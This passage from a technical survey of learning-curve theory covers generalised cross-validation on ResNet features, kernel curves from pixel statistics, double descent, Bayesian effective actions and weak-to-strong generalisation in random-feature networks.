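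Wei and colleagues meet this objection by predicting test error from the training set alone. They use generalised cross-validation (GCV), an estimate that Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced in 1978:

GCV = (training error) / [(1/n) Σᵢ λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ)]², with i running from 1 to n.

The numbers λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of inner products between the training samples' features, divided by n. Craven and Wahba derived the formula heuristically, by modifying cross-validation so that rotating the data would not change the result.

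Wei and colleagues show that the formula follows from the effective ridge κ. The random-matrix law behind κ implies that the average of 1/(λ + λ̂ᵢ) is close to 1/κ, so the expression in square brackets is close to λ/κ. This makes it possible to estimate κ without knowing the true covariance. To relate the training error to the test error, they write the training error for noiseless labels as

λ² × (d/dλ) [βᵀ λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ β].

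As for the linear student, λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ acts like κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹. Making this replacement and differentiating gives

λ² (dκ/dλ) Σᵢ λᵢβᵢ²/(κ + λᵢ)².

This is the linear student's test error with λ² in place of κ², so the training error is (λ/κ)² times the test error. Dividing the training error by the square of the bracket gives the test error.

Least squares with 300 samples and 100 inputs is a simple check. Of the 300 eigenvalues, 200 are zero. As λ goes to zero, each zero eigenvalue contributes 1 to the sum and the others contribute nothing, so the bracket is 2/3. The training error is 0.67 times the noise variance. Dividing by the square of the bracket, 4/9, gives 1.5 times the noise variance, which is the correct test error against noisy labels. When the student has more features than samples, the training error and the bracket both go to zero with λ, but the training error divided by the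 square of the bracket approaches a definite value, so the estimate works even for a student that fits every label.

Wei and colleagues prove that the error of GCV shrinks roughly like 1/(λ√n) whenever the random-matrix law holds. The result holds for any ratio of features to samples and for arbitrarily large teacher weights. The bound is weak for penalties λ of order 1/n, which are natural in practice, and GCV's measured accuracy is also slightly lower when the penalty is small.

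Wei and colleagues tested GCV on the tangent features of ResNets, which are large, finite-width image-recognition networks. The largest, ResNet-101, has 44 million weights, and they used it with up to 75,750 photographs of food. In four of the five tests, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ridge regression on such features can come close to the accuracy of training the whole network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it misclassified 19.0% of test images, compared with 15.9% after further training of all layers and 33.9% for a linear fit to the last layer's outputs.

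The table shows how strongly three estimates correlate with the true test error as the sample size and the ridge penalty vary.

| Data and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
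| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

GCV's predictions were also close to the true error, which even a perfect correlation would not guarantee, since they could still be off by a constant factor. Over 90% were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. On this scale, always predicting the average label gives an error of at most 1.

The weight norm is the length of the fitted weight vector divided by √n. All five correlations are negative, although the norm's presence in many classical upper bounds on test error would suggest a positive correlation. The eigenvalue estimate assumes that the teacher has no preferred direction. Wei and colleagues chose the estimate's signal strength and noise level to match the true errors as well as possible, but it still failed almost completely for the untrained network. A good estimate therefore has to account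 for alignment. GCV does so through the training error, which depends on the labels.

GCV estimates squared error, so it does not predict how many images a student will misclassify. It also estimates the error only at the current sample size, while predicting the benefit of more data requires knowing how fast the learning curve falls.

### Why pretrained features learn faster

In the power-law theory for noiseless labels and the best ridge penalty, the error falls like n^(−γ−δ), where γ describes the decay of the eigenvalues and δ the alignment. Wei and colleagues estimated γ from κ rather than from the sample's eigenvalues, because they found that these approach the true ones so slowly that the apparent slope depends on the sample size. Without a penalty, 1/κ grows like n^(1+γ), and the training inputs alone are enough to estimate it. To estimate δ, they used yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, which should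 grow like κ^(−(1−δ)/(1+γ)).

If the random-matrix law holds, the same quantity should depend on n and λ only through κ. Wei and colleagues plotted it against their estimate of κ, and the curves for different sample sizes almost coincided.

| Data and network | γ | δ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
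| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, untrained ResNet-34 | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

In the table, pretraining lowers γ in all three pairs, so the variance is spread over more directions. This contradicts the common explanation that pretraining compresses images into a few important directions, which would make the eigenvalues decay faster. The error still falls faster with pretraining because the directions in which the features vary most become more useful for predicting the labels, which raises δ by more than γ drops. For CIFAR-10, γ falls by 0.265 and δ rises by 0.379.

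The negative values of δ also explain why the weight norm fails. When δ is negative, the teacher's coefficients grow from the leading directions to the later ones. The student learns more of these directions as n increases, and without a penalty the squared length of its weights grows like n^(1−δ). Dividing by n leaves n^(−δ), which still increases with n, so the weight norm rises while the test error falls.

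All six predicted exponents are too high, by 3% to 17%, and even these small differences matter for long-range forecasts. Halving the error of the pretrained CIFAR-10 student would take about 46 times as much data under the predicted exponent and about 72 times as much under the measured one. For the untrained network, the measured exponent implies a factor of more than 100,000. Wei and colleagues estimated and checked the exponents on the same data sets, so the agreement supports the power-law theory but does not test extrapolation to much larger samples.

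### Kernel curves from pixel statistics

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, calculate the kernel's eigenvalues from the covariance of the pixels, without building the table of similarities between images. For Gaussian inputs with variances v₁, v₂, … along their principal directions, they approximate each eigenfunction as a product of Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian variables, in the coordinates along these directions. They approximate its eigenvalue as a constant that depends on the total degree, multiplied by vᵢ once for each power of coordinate i. For example, a term that is quadratic in direction 1 and linear in direction 2 has an eigenvalue proportional to v₁²v₂. The constants come from the kernel's formula. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, each additional degree contributes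 a factor of 1/σ².

Karkada and colleagues prove the approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limits, for a very wide Gaussian kernel and for a kernel whose constants shrink quickly with degree. They use the resulting eigenvalues in the κ formula for three large image collections. CIFAR-5m contains over five million artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10, SVHN contains over 600,000 photographed house-number digits, and ImageNet-32 is a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet. For artificial labels that are a known polynomial of the principal coordinates, the pixel covariance is enough to predict the learning curve and the number of samples the student needs to reduce its error to 0.5. Neither prediction requires labelled examples or a trained student.

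Real labels require an additional measurement, because nobody knows in advance how a label such as "vehicle" depends on the pixels. Karkada and colleagues estimate the coefficients of 30,000 polynomials from 80,000 labelled images. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap, and estimating each coefficient separately would count some of the labels' variance more than once. To avoid this, they remove the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting with the lowest degrees. The predicted curves then agree well with experiments on real tasks, such as separating vehicles from animals or even house-number digits from odd ones.

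The objection about description still applies to these real tasks, since Karkada and colleagues aim to predict the curve only up to about the number of labelled images used to measure the coefficients. But the coefficients do not depend on the kernel, so measuring them once is enough to predict the curves of many kernels before training any of them.

The approximation works only if the kernel is wide enough and the data are roughly Gaussian. For the Laplace and ReLU tangent kernels, the data's variance must also be spread over many directions. Karkada and colleagues measure this spread by the effective dimension (Σᵢvᵢ)²/Σᵢvᵢ², where vᵢ is the variance in direction i. CIFAR-5m images have 3,072 pixel values but an effective dimension of only about 9, and good agreement with the Laplace kernel requires about 20. In some experiments, they evened out the variances slightly and rescaled every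 image to the same length to bring the data closer to the theory's assumptions.

This method is less accurate on simpler data sets because they are less Gaussian. Its predictions get worse from CIFAR-5m to SVHN to MNIST, and are worst for a table of mushroom characteristics. But Canatar and colleagues predicted MNIST curves accurately with the κ formula when they computed the eigenvalues directly from the kernel. This suggests that the error on MNIST comes from calculating the kernel's eigenvalues from pixel covariances, and not from the κ formula itself.

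## Tests against networks trained in full

### Double descent with every layer trained

Fully trained networks also show double descent, but the peak can come at a far smaller width than with a frozen first layer. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained two-layer networks of many widths on 4,000 MNIST digits, using squared loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A network with H hidden units has 795H + 10 parameters, including offsets, and must fit 40,000 numbers, because each digit has one target for each of the ten classes. The test error peaked where these two counts are equal, at about 50 hidden units. With a frozen first layer, each output would have only one adjustable weight per hidden unit, and the peak would come at about 4,000 units. The peak still comes where the network first becomes able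 to fit its data, but the rule N = n no longer gives its position.

Narrow networks are hard to train, which can hide the peak. Belkin and colleagues therefore started each network below the threshold from the weights of a smaller trained one, and started the wider networks from random weights. This change in procedure at the threshold could have contributed to the peak. But when they used random starting weights for every network, the results varied more and the peak was still clearly visible.

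In deeper networks, the parameter count is a poor predictor of where test error peaks. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with effective model complexity, the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error. This number depends on the labels and the training time as well as the architecture. The paper proposes that test error can peak when the effective complexity is close to n. Label noise, data augmentation and additional samples all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak to wider networks, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the hypothesis provides no formula for the effective complexity or the height of the peak.

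The table shows where they found peaks. The small network has five layers, and a dash means that they reported no result.

| Task and network | Peak in width, no added label noise | Peak in width, added label noise | Peak in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam | no | yes | only with added noise |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network, SGD | no | yes | only with added noise |
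| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network, Adam | yes | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam | yes | yes | only with added noise |
| CIFAR-100, small convolutional network, SGD | yes | – | no |
| Translation, transformer | yes | – | no |

On CIFAR-10 without added noise, the error usually plateaued near the threshold instead of peaking. In the frozen-layer theory, any part of the teacher that the student cannot learn acts as noise, which may explain why other tasks have a peak even with clean labels. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so networks near the threshold plausibly miss more of its rule. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise treat added label noise as a stand-in for a harder rule.

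The peak in test error during training is harder to explain with the simplest theory. In a large ResNet18 trained on noisy labels, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the noise, and then fell again. Stopping gradient descent early acts much like a ridge penalty. For the linear student with isotropic inputs, the error has a single minimum as the penalty shrinks, so test error in that model should rise once, at the end of training, and not fall again.

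More data can also hurt trained networks. Transformers of certain sizes translated worse after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. Over a range of widths, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did not improve with four times as much data. Similarly, the random-feature curve at N = 600 rises as n approaches the threshold. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that experiments on deep networks have found two separate peaks as the sample grows, and that in the matching random-feature theory these peaks come from label noise and the nonlinearity of the activation function.

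### When the peak disappears

A well-chosen penalty largely removes the peak in trained networks, as it does for the linear student. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, tested this with the small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, which has a peak even without added noise. When they tuned the weight decay (a ridge penalty on the network's weights) separately for each width, the test error fell almost steadily as the network widened. No single penalty was best at every width. Even for linear students, tuning does not always stop the error from rising as samples are added. They constructed a two-dimensional problem with uneven label noise in which the best-tuned error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one sample to above 8.179 with two.

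Early stopping often removes the peak too. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception in their 2019 experiments. ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise still showed a peak even when each network was stopped at its lowest test error.

These remedies may explain why double descent is rarely seen in large models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, and suggest regularisation as a reason. Some networks may also be too small to come near the threshold. By the counting rule of Belkin and colleagues, fitting ImageNet's million images in a thousand classes could take a billion parameters, more than many networks for that task had. With small data sets, even narrow networks can be past the threshold. *Penalizing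 Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) describes two-layer ReLU networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units on MNIST. Ten units or fewer were enough to fit every training set, so only the second descent appeared.

Double descent is weak evidence that the frozen-layer theory describes a trained network, because very different models also show it. Belkin and colleagues found it in random forests, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model. Whether the theory predicts the size of the error is a stricter test.

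### A kernel rescaled by one number

The closest quantitative test so far uses two-layer networks with both layers trained by noisy gradient descent. Each step follows the gradient and adds random noise, whose strength depends on a temperature T. After a long run, the weights are a random draw from a fixed distribution, with density proportional to a Gaussian prior, which favours small weights, times exp(−L/T), where L is half the summed squared training error. This distribution is the Bayesian posterior if the labels have noise of variance T. The theory predicts the average test error of networks drawn from this posterior, so it does not have to describe how the weights change during training.

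In this work "proportional" means that n and N grow together with n/N fixed. The training images are given, and the theory uses their actual inner products. If N grows while n stays fixed, the network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Let K be the n × n matrix of its covariances at the training inputs, and y the vector of labels. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, found that when N is comparable to n, the matrix K turns into qK, where q is a single number. Eliminating one of the two variables in their effective action leaves a function of q alone, and q is the value that minimises it:

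S(q) = q − 1 − log q + (1/N)[log det(I + qK/T) + yᵀ(qK + TI)⁻¹y].

The first three terms, q − 1 − log q, come from the prior. They measure how unusual an output scale q is before training, when the overall scale of a finite network's outputs varies from one random network to the next. The square bracket measures how badly a Gaussian process with covariance qK, plus noise of variance T, fits the labels. Up to a constant, it is minus twice the log-probability of the labels under that process. When N is much larger than n, the bracket has little effect and q is 1, but the labels can shift q away from 1 when N and n are comparable.

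The derivation assumes that certain weighted sums of a hidden unit's outputs over the training set are Gaussian. A generalised central limit theorem supports this assumption, and Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that the result is exact for one hidden layer. The version above requires an activation function with zero mean, such as erf.

At zero temperature the network fits every label, and q is the positive solution of

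q² − (1 − n/N)q − (n/N)s = 0, with s = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

The number s compares the labels with typical outputs of the infinitely wide network. It is about 1 if they look like such outputs, below 1 if they are smaller or smoother, and above 1 if they are larger or more irregular. For n = 1,000 the equation gives these scales:

| Hidden units N | q if s = 0.5 | q if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 1 |
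| 4,000 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 1.74 |

At zero temperature, the average prediction does not depend on q and equals that of an infinitely wide network. Individual networks scatter around this average with a variance proportional to q. A narrow network therefore performs better than a wide one when s is below 1 and worse when s is above 1. At higher temperatures, q also affects the average prediction, but only as a change of ridge penalty would, because using qK with noise T gives the same average as using K with noise T/q. In both cases, kernel regression with a suitable penalty can match the average prediction obtained by training the first layer.

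### The predictions against noisy gradient descent

Pacelli and colleagues compared the formula with erf networks trained on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They averaged the measured errors over 450 networks, sampled every 10,000 steps. The theory also predicts that a stronger penalty on the output weights should lower the error at every width and eventually make width irrelevant, because the scatter between networks vanishes. Experiments with 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 MNIST digits showed both effects.

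*Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) reports more extensive tests on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 at three temperatures. Some experiments varied the width with a fixed training set of 1,000 images, while others increased the sample with the width to keep n/N at 1/4. The measured errors closely followed the predicted curves. With 1,000 samples, narrower networks did better than the infinite-width prediction on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the error curves for T = 0.03 and T = 0.1 crossed as the width changed, as the theory had predicted.

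The design with n/N = 1/4 tests a fairly small correction. If s is between 0.5 and 2, the zero-temperature formula puts q between 0.89 and 1.18. Narrow networks with 1,000 samples are a harder test, and their measured errors deviated slightly from the theory. Baglioni and colleagues expected this because the formula holds only in the limit of large N. But narrow networks also have the largest n/N, so these deviations alone cannot show whether the cause is finite size or an effect that the single number q does not capture.

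The number of weights also makes the good agreement less surprising. A network with 1,000 hidden units and 784 inputs has 784,000 first-layer weights, and 1,000 images cannot determine many of them. In the theory of networks with trained first layers, student units align with teacher units only when there are about as many samples as weights. Barbier and colleagues likewise summarise the work on n proportional to N as describing a regime where limited feature learning makes the network equivalent to an optimally regularised kernel.

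### Changes that one number misses

The first layer changes in this regime, though this is hard to see in the predictions. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) calculated the distance between the average hidden-layer outputs of two classes. Training changes the similarity of any two images by only about 1/N, but the distance sums over so many pairs that the total change stays finite. For airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, the distance peaks at an intermediate temperature. The peak nearly disappears when the labels are random and fades as the width increases. The first-layer weights also become correlated with one another, almost in proportion to n/N. Features can therefore depend on the labels without improving the average prediction.

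Other architectures need more than the single number q. For a network with D outputs, a D × D matrix replaces q, because the outputs share hidden units and become correlated. *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks* (2024) reports that the predicted correlations match the measured ones quantitatively. In convolutional networks, each pair of image positions has its own scale, according to *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024). Training can then emphasise some parts of the image over others, which is impossible with a single scale.

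*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate theory in which each hidden layer adds at most one scale. For erf networks with 200 units per layer on MNIST, the predicted and measured test errors agreed with an R² of 0.999. Across all experiments, the theory worked for up to about ten layers and a thousand samples. It was less accurate when depth and sample size were both large, and beyond five layers the posterior could have metastable states. In the theory, the output scaling that encourages feature learning improves test error mainly by reducing the scatter between networks, and changes the average prediction much less.

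*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the rescaled kernel fails for Gaussian inputs under feature-learning scaling, with n proportional to d. In this setting, finite networks can learn quadratic and cubic parts of the target, whereas a rescaled kernel needs about d² samples to learn the quadratic part alone. A trained network can use the linear part to find the relevant input directions, as it can with one large gradient step.

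### Tasks on which fixed features lose

A simple example has inputs in four equally common clusters, arranged like the exclusive-or function, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. The clusters centred at c and −c have label +1, and those at e and −e have label −1, where c and e are perpendicular and have length 3. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear function separates them. A frozen network with n and N proportional to d learns only linear functions here, so it does no better than chance. The best possible classifier predicts +1 when |c·x| is larger than |e·x| and −1 otherwise, and is wrong 3.3% of the time. Four ReLU units can compute this rule exactly, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

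Maria Refinetti and co-workers analysed this kind of task in 2021, with the number of samples proportional to d. Small trained networks came close to the best possible error, while random features and kernel methods did not. Adding hidden units sped up training but did not lower the final error. The gap between the methods depends on the distance between clusters. If the centres are far enough from the origin, the inputs vary most along the directions that determine the label, and random features can also detect the quadratic difference.

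Behrooz Ghorbani and co-workers made this dependence precise in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020). In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions, and the variance in each of these is r times that in each of the others. Each informative direction has a share of 1/(d₀ + (d − d₀)/r) of the total variance. The denominator acts as an effective dimension for kernels, which need on the order of its square in samples to learn quadratic functions. With d = 3,072 and d₀ = 50, raising r from 1 to 100 reduces the effective dimension from 3,072 to about 80, and the corresponding number of quadratic terms from 4.7 million to about 3,200. A network that finds the 50 informative directions must fit only 1,275 quadratic terms, whatever r is.

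This explains how kernels can nearly match networks on some image data and fail badly on others. Ghorbani and co-workers tested the idea by adding noise to the high-frequency components of images, which spreads variance into uninformative directions. The noise hurt kernel methods much more than trained networks. This supports their explanation more directly than comparing two data sets would, because only the noise changes.

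On ordinary images, fixed features could raise test error by a constant factor or make it fall more slowly as data grow. Nikhil Vyas, Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran found in 2022 that, in realistic image tasks, the test error of finite networks fell with a clearly better exponent than that of their tangent kernels at initialisation, so the gap widened with more data. Computing the kernel after the network had learned from a fixed number of samples improved the kernel's performance, but its exponent remained worse than the network's. They also found that the tangent kernel kept changing through most of training, whereas the κ formula can accurately predict the learning curve only for a given kernel.

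### Tasks on which kernels win

Kernels often outperform fully connected networks on images. In a large 2020 study, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues found that infinite-width kernels outperformed finite fully connected networks but did worse than finite convolutional ones. Large learning rates and weight decay also made finite networks behave less like their kernels. In 2025, Corti and colleagues still described the advantage of kernels over fully connected networks as a consistent finding for most vision tasks.

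The rescaling theory predicts this pattern. The average prediction of a fully connected network with one output matches that of a kernel method, and individual networks scatter around that average. Kernel regression with a well-chosen penalty should therefore do better than an individual network. Convolutional networks can improve on their fixed kernel by changing the scale at each pair of image positions. The Google networks were trained differently from the Bayesian ones, so the match supports the explanation but does not prove it.

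Feature learning can also make predictions worse. Leonardo Petrini and co-workers argued in 2022 that it leads networks to rely on a few directions, which helps when the target depends only on those directions. If the target varies smoothly along many directions, a sparse set of features gives a rougher prediction than a kernel does. They calculated how the error falls with n for smooth random functions on a sphere and found that lazy training generalises better, even in high dimension. In their experiments on image benchmarks, feature learning made the predictors of fully connected networks less smooth under small deformations.

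These comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 survey by Simon, Kunin and colleagues, still cites the papers by Ghorbani and Vyas for the conclusion that linearised networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs. The survey also cites evidence from 2023 and 2025 that fine-tuning a language model happens in a nearly linear regime. If so, a fixed-feature theory may describe the fine-tuning of a large model much better than its pretraining.

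### The dispute over what solvable models are for

Simon and colleagues argue that solvable models are useful even where they are unrealistic. In their view, simple networks reveal mechanisms to look for in large ones, much as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom help physicists understand complicated matter. Their evidence includes linearised networks, for which theory predicts average test errors from the structure of the data and experiments confirm the predictions. They acknowledge that linearised networks lack feature learning and avoid the difficult, non-convex part of training. Other solvable models do learn features, but each covers only part of the problem, and no common framework joins them yet.

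A year earlier, Jeffares and van der Schaar had argued against much of this research. They argue that double descent and grokking rarely cause problems for people who train large models, so explaining them one at a time may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. Two explanations can be equally accurate while only one helps to improve a network. They want researchers to keep studying these phenomena, but as extreme cases for testing broad theories, with more attempts at falsification and preregistered experiments.

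The objection is strong against a model built to reproduce a single curve, since many different models produce double descent. It is weaker against the κ formula and the effective action, which predict measured errors for several data sets and could have been wrong. The practical benefits are still modest. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning. One of their best examples of a useful result is a rule for transferring learning rates and other settings from small networks to large ones. It came from studying the infinite-width limit in which features do change, so it supports solvable models in general more than those with frozen features.

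Both papers hold that a theory should make predictions that experiments can refute, but they treat unusual cases differently. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted settings, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar value such settings as possible sources of counterexamples. A theory that fails to predict the second descent in training time, for instance, would count as refuted on Jeffares and van der Schaar's view, but as used outside its range on Simon and colleagues' view.

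## Using the model to explain weak supervision and shifted data

Theorists also use random-feature networks to explain effects first seen in much larger networks. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found this effect when they fine-tuned large language models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. The setup was an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

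Burns and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers, which is its improvement over the small model divided by the improvement it would make if trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that favours confident predictions. Results were much poorer on reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They suggest that pretraining makes this recovery possible, because the large model already represents the task well and the weak labels only need to elicit what it has already learned.

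Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, reproduced the effect without any pretraining. Their supervisor is a frozen network with N hidden units, fitted to the teacher f* with unlimited data, so all its errors come from its limited width. Their student is an infinitely wide frozen network that sees only the supervisor's outputs. It starts from zero and trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. (They call the supervisor the teacher and f* the target.)

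### Errors that the student learns last

Suppose f* is linear with variance 1, there are 100 inputs, and the supervisor has 600 ReLU units. With so few units, the nonlinear remainders do not cancel completely, so the supervisor recovers only 94% of f* on average and adds an unwanted function that depends on its random first layer.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give a formula for how much the shortfall and the unwanted function each contribute to the squared error. If m is the missed share, here 0.062, the shortfall contributes m² and the unwanted function contributes m(1 − m), for a total of m. The proportional limit gave 0.067 for this network, while 0.062 comes from counting the quadratic terms individually at d = 100. About 84% of the unwanted function's variance is quadratic, 14% is of higher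 degree and 1% is linear.

The student learns these parts of its labels at different speeds. After gradient flow for time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λᵢt) of the component with kernel eigenvalue λᵢ. A linear term's eigenvalue is about 160 times a quadratic term's, so the student learns nearly all of the linear part before it learns much of the quadratic part. The table shows the resulting errors, with time in units of 1/λᵢ for the linear terms.

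| Training time | Linear part learned | Quadratic part learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 86% | 1% | 0.036 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 5% | 0.0048 |
| 100 | 100% | 47% | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.054 |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0.062 |

At time 8, the student's error is a thirteenth of the supervisor's. With more training, the student starts to reproduce the unwanted quadratic function. An infinitely wide student can represent the supervisor's output exactly, so it eventually copies that output and has the same error.

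A ridge penalty works similarly. With unlimited data, a student with penalty λ keeps a share λᵢ/(λ + λᵢ) of each component. If λ lies between the linear and quadratic eigenvalues, the student keeps most of the linear part and suppresses most of the rest. This share changes more gradually with λᵢ than the share under early stopping, so the penalty separates the linear part from the rest less cleanly. The best penalty in the example gives an error of 0.010.

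### How far the error can fall

Neither method restores the 6% of f* that the supervisor misses on average. This shortfall alone leaves an error of m², the square of the supervisor's error. Medvedev and colleagues proved a similar limit, that the student's error is at least ¾L² when f* has variance 1 and the supervisor's error is L. Their bound applies to students that start from zero, but not to one fine-tuned from pretrained weights.

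They also studied how close a student can get to this limit. For networks with a linear activation, they proved that the student's error can fall like L². For ReLU networks, they proved that the student beats its supervisor when f* is an even polynomial. They derived an exponent of 1.49 for the improvement by assuming that Gaussian variables can replace the features. Their simulations gave exponents of 1.85 and 2.03, which suggested that 1.49 was too pessimistic.

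Oliveira and Paquette obtain the exponent 2 for ReLU when f* is a polynomial of a single degree k on the sphere, where k is 1 or even. If N = d^a with a > k, the supervisor's error is of order d^(−(a−k)), and the well-stopped student's error is of the order of the square of the supervisor's error. For quadratic f* and N = d³ hidden units, these errors are of order 1/d and 1/d². The theorems are about the error formula, and applying them to real ReLU networks requires assuming that the networks follow it. This assumption again includes Gaussian replacement. Simulations with d = 8, 16 and 28 closely match the formula.

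The student can improve less on its supervisor when the teacher f* has parts of several degrees. In one example, f* is mostly quadratic with a small degree-four part of variance proportional to d^(−5), and the supervisor has d⁵ units. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's degree-four errors. The student's best error is of order d^(−5) and the supervisor's is of order d^(−3), so the student's error scales as the supervisor's error to the power 5/3. In another example, the supervisor has only d³ units, too few to learn a degree-four part whose variance is proportional to 1/d. The student cannot recover this part because it is missing from the labels, so it improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor.

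### Noisy labels and finite samples

In these results the supervisor has unlimited data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, give both networks finite samples, finite widths and ridge penalties. They assume that the eigenvalues and teacher coefficients follow the power laws described earlier with exponents γ and c.

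With noisy labels, a supervisor whose penalty is too small improves more slowly than the best possible rate, or not at all. In the earlier example with γ = 0.5 and c = 1, the error of a very wide network without a penalty levelled off above zero. A student trained only on this network's outputs can still reach the best rate, n^(−1/2). The student needs a suitable penalty, at least as many samples as the supervisor had, and a width of at least order √n.

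The student improves the rate only if it learns fewer directions than its supervisor, because it then leaves out directions in which the supervisor mostly fitted noise. It can never achieve a better exponent than an optimally tuned supervisor. With unlimited samples, the student must be narrower than the supervisor to improve the rate. In these cases the supervisor is weak because it is poorly tuned, and the student does not need to be a larger model.

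Size does matter in a second case, where the supervisor's error comes mainly from its limited width. This can happen even with noiseless labels. A wider student can then improve the rate if the teacher's coefficients shrink fast enough, which requires c > 1 + γ.

The power laws follow from a formula for the student's error. Wu and colleagues prove that the true error is close to the formula in absolute terms, which is enough to establish the power laws only when the error falls slowly. They conjecture that the relative difference is also small. The formula was accurate in simulations with Gaussian features and on MNIST. It does not cover early stopping.

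A shortage of labels can have the same effect as a penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are the same linear model, both fully trained without a penalty. The student still outperforms the supervisor at some sample sizes. It misses too much of the signal if it has too few of the supervisor's labels, and it copies the supervisor's noise if it has too many. In between, the self-induced regularisation of a small sample removes more noise than signal. Depending on the noise and the eigenvalue decay, the useful sample sizes can form two separate ranges.

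### Test inputs from another distribution

A second effect concerns models tested on inputs unlike their training data. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and co-workers compared image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1, a set with slightly different images. Plotting accuracy on one set against accuracy on the other gave close to a straight line, and a classifier that was one percentage point better on CIFAR-10 tended to be 1.7 points better on CIFAR-10.1.

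Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derived such a line for random features in the proportional regime. The training and test inputs are Gaussian with different covariances, and the same linear teacher labels both. The teacher's direction is random. Without a ridge penalty, and with more hidden units than samples, the error on either distribution has the form

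E = A + C × n/(N − n).

The constants A and C depend on the test distribution but not on the width N. As N changes, both errors are therefore linear in n/(N − n), so plotting one against the other gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two values of C.

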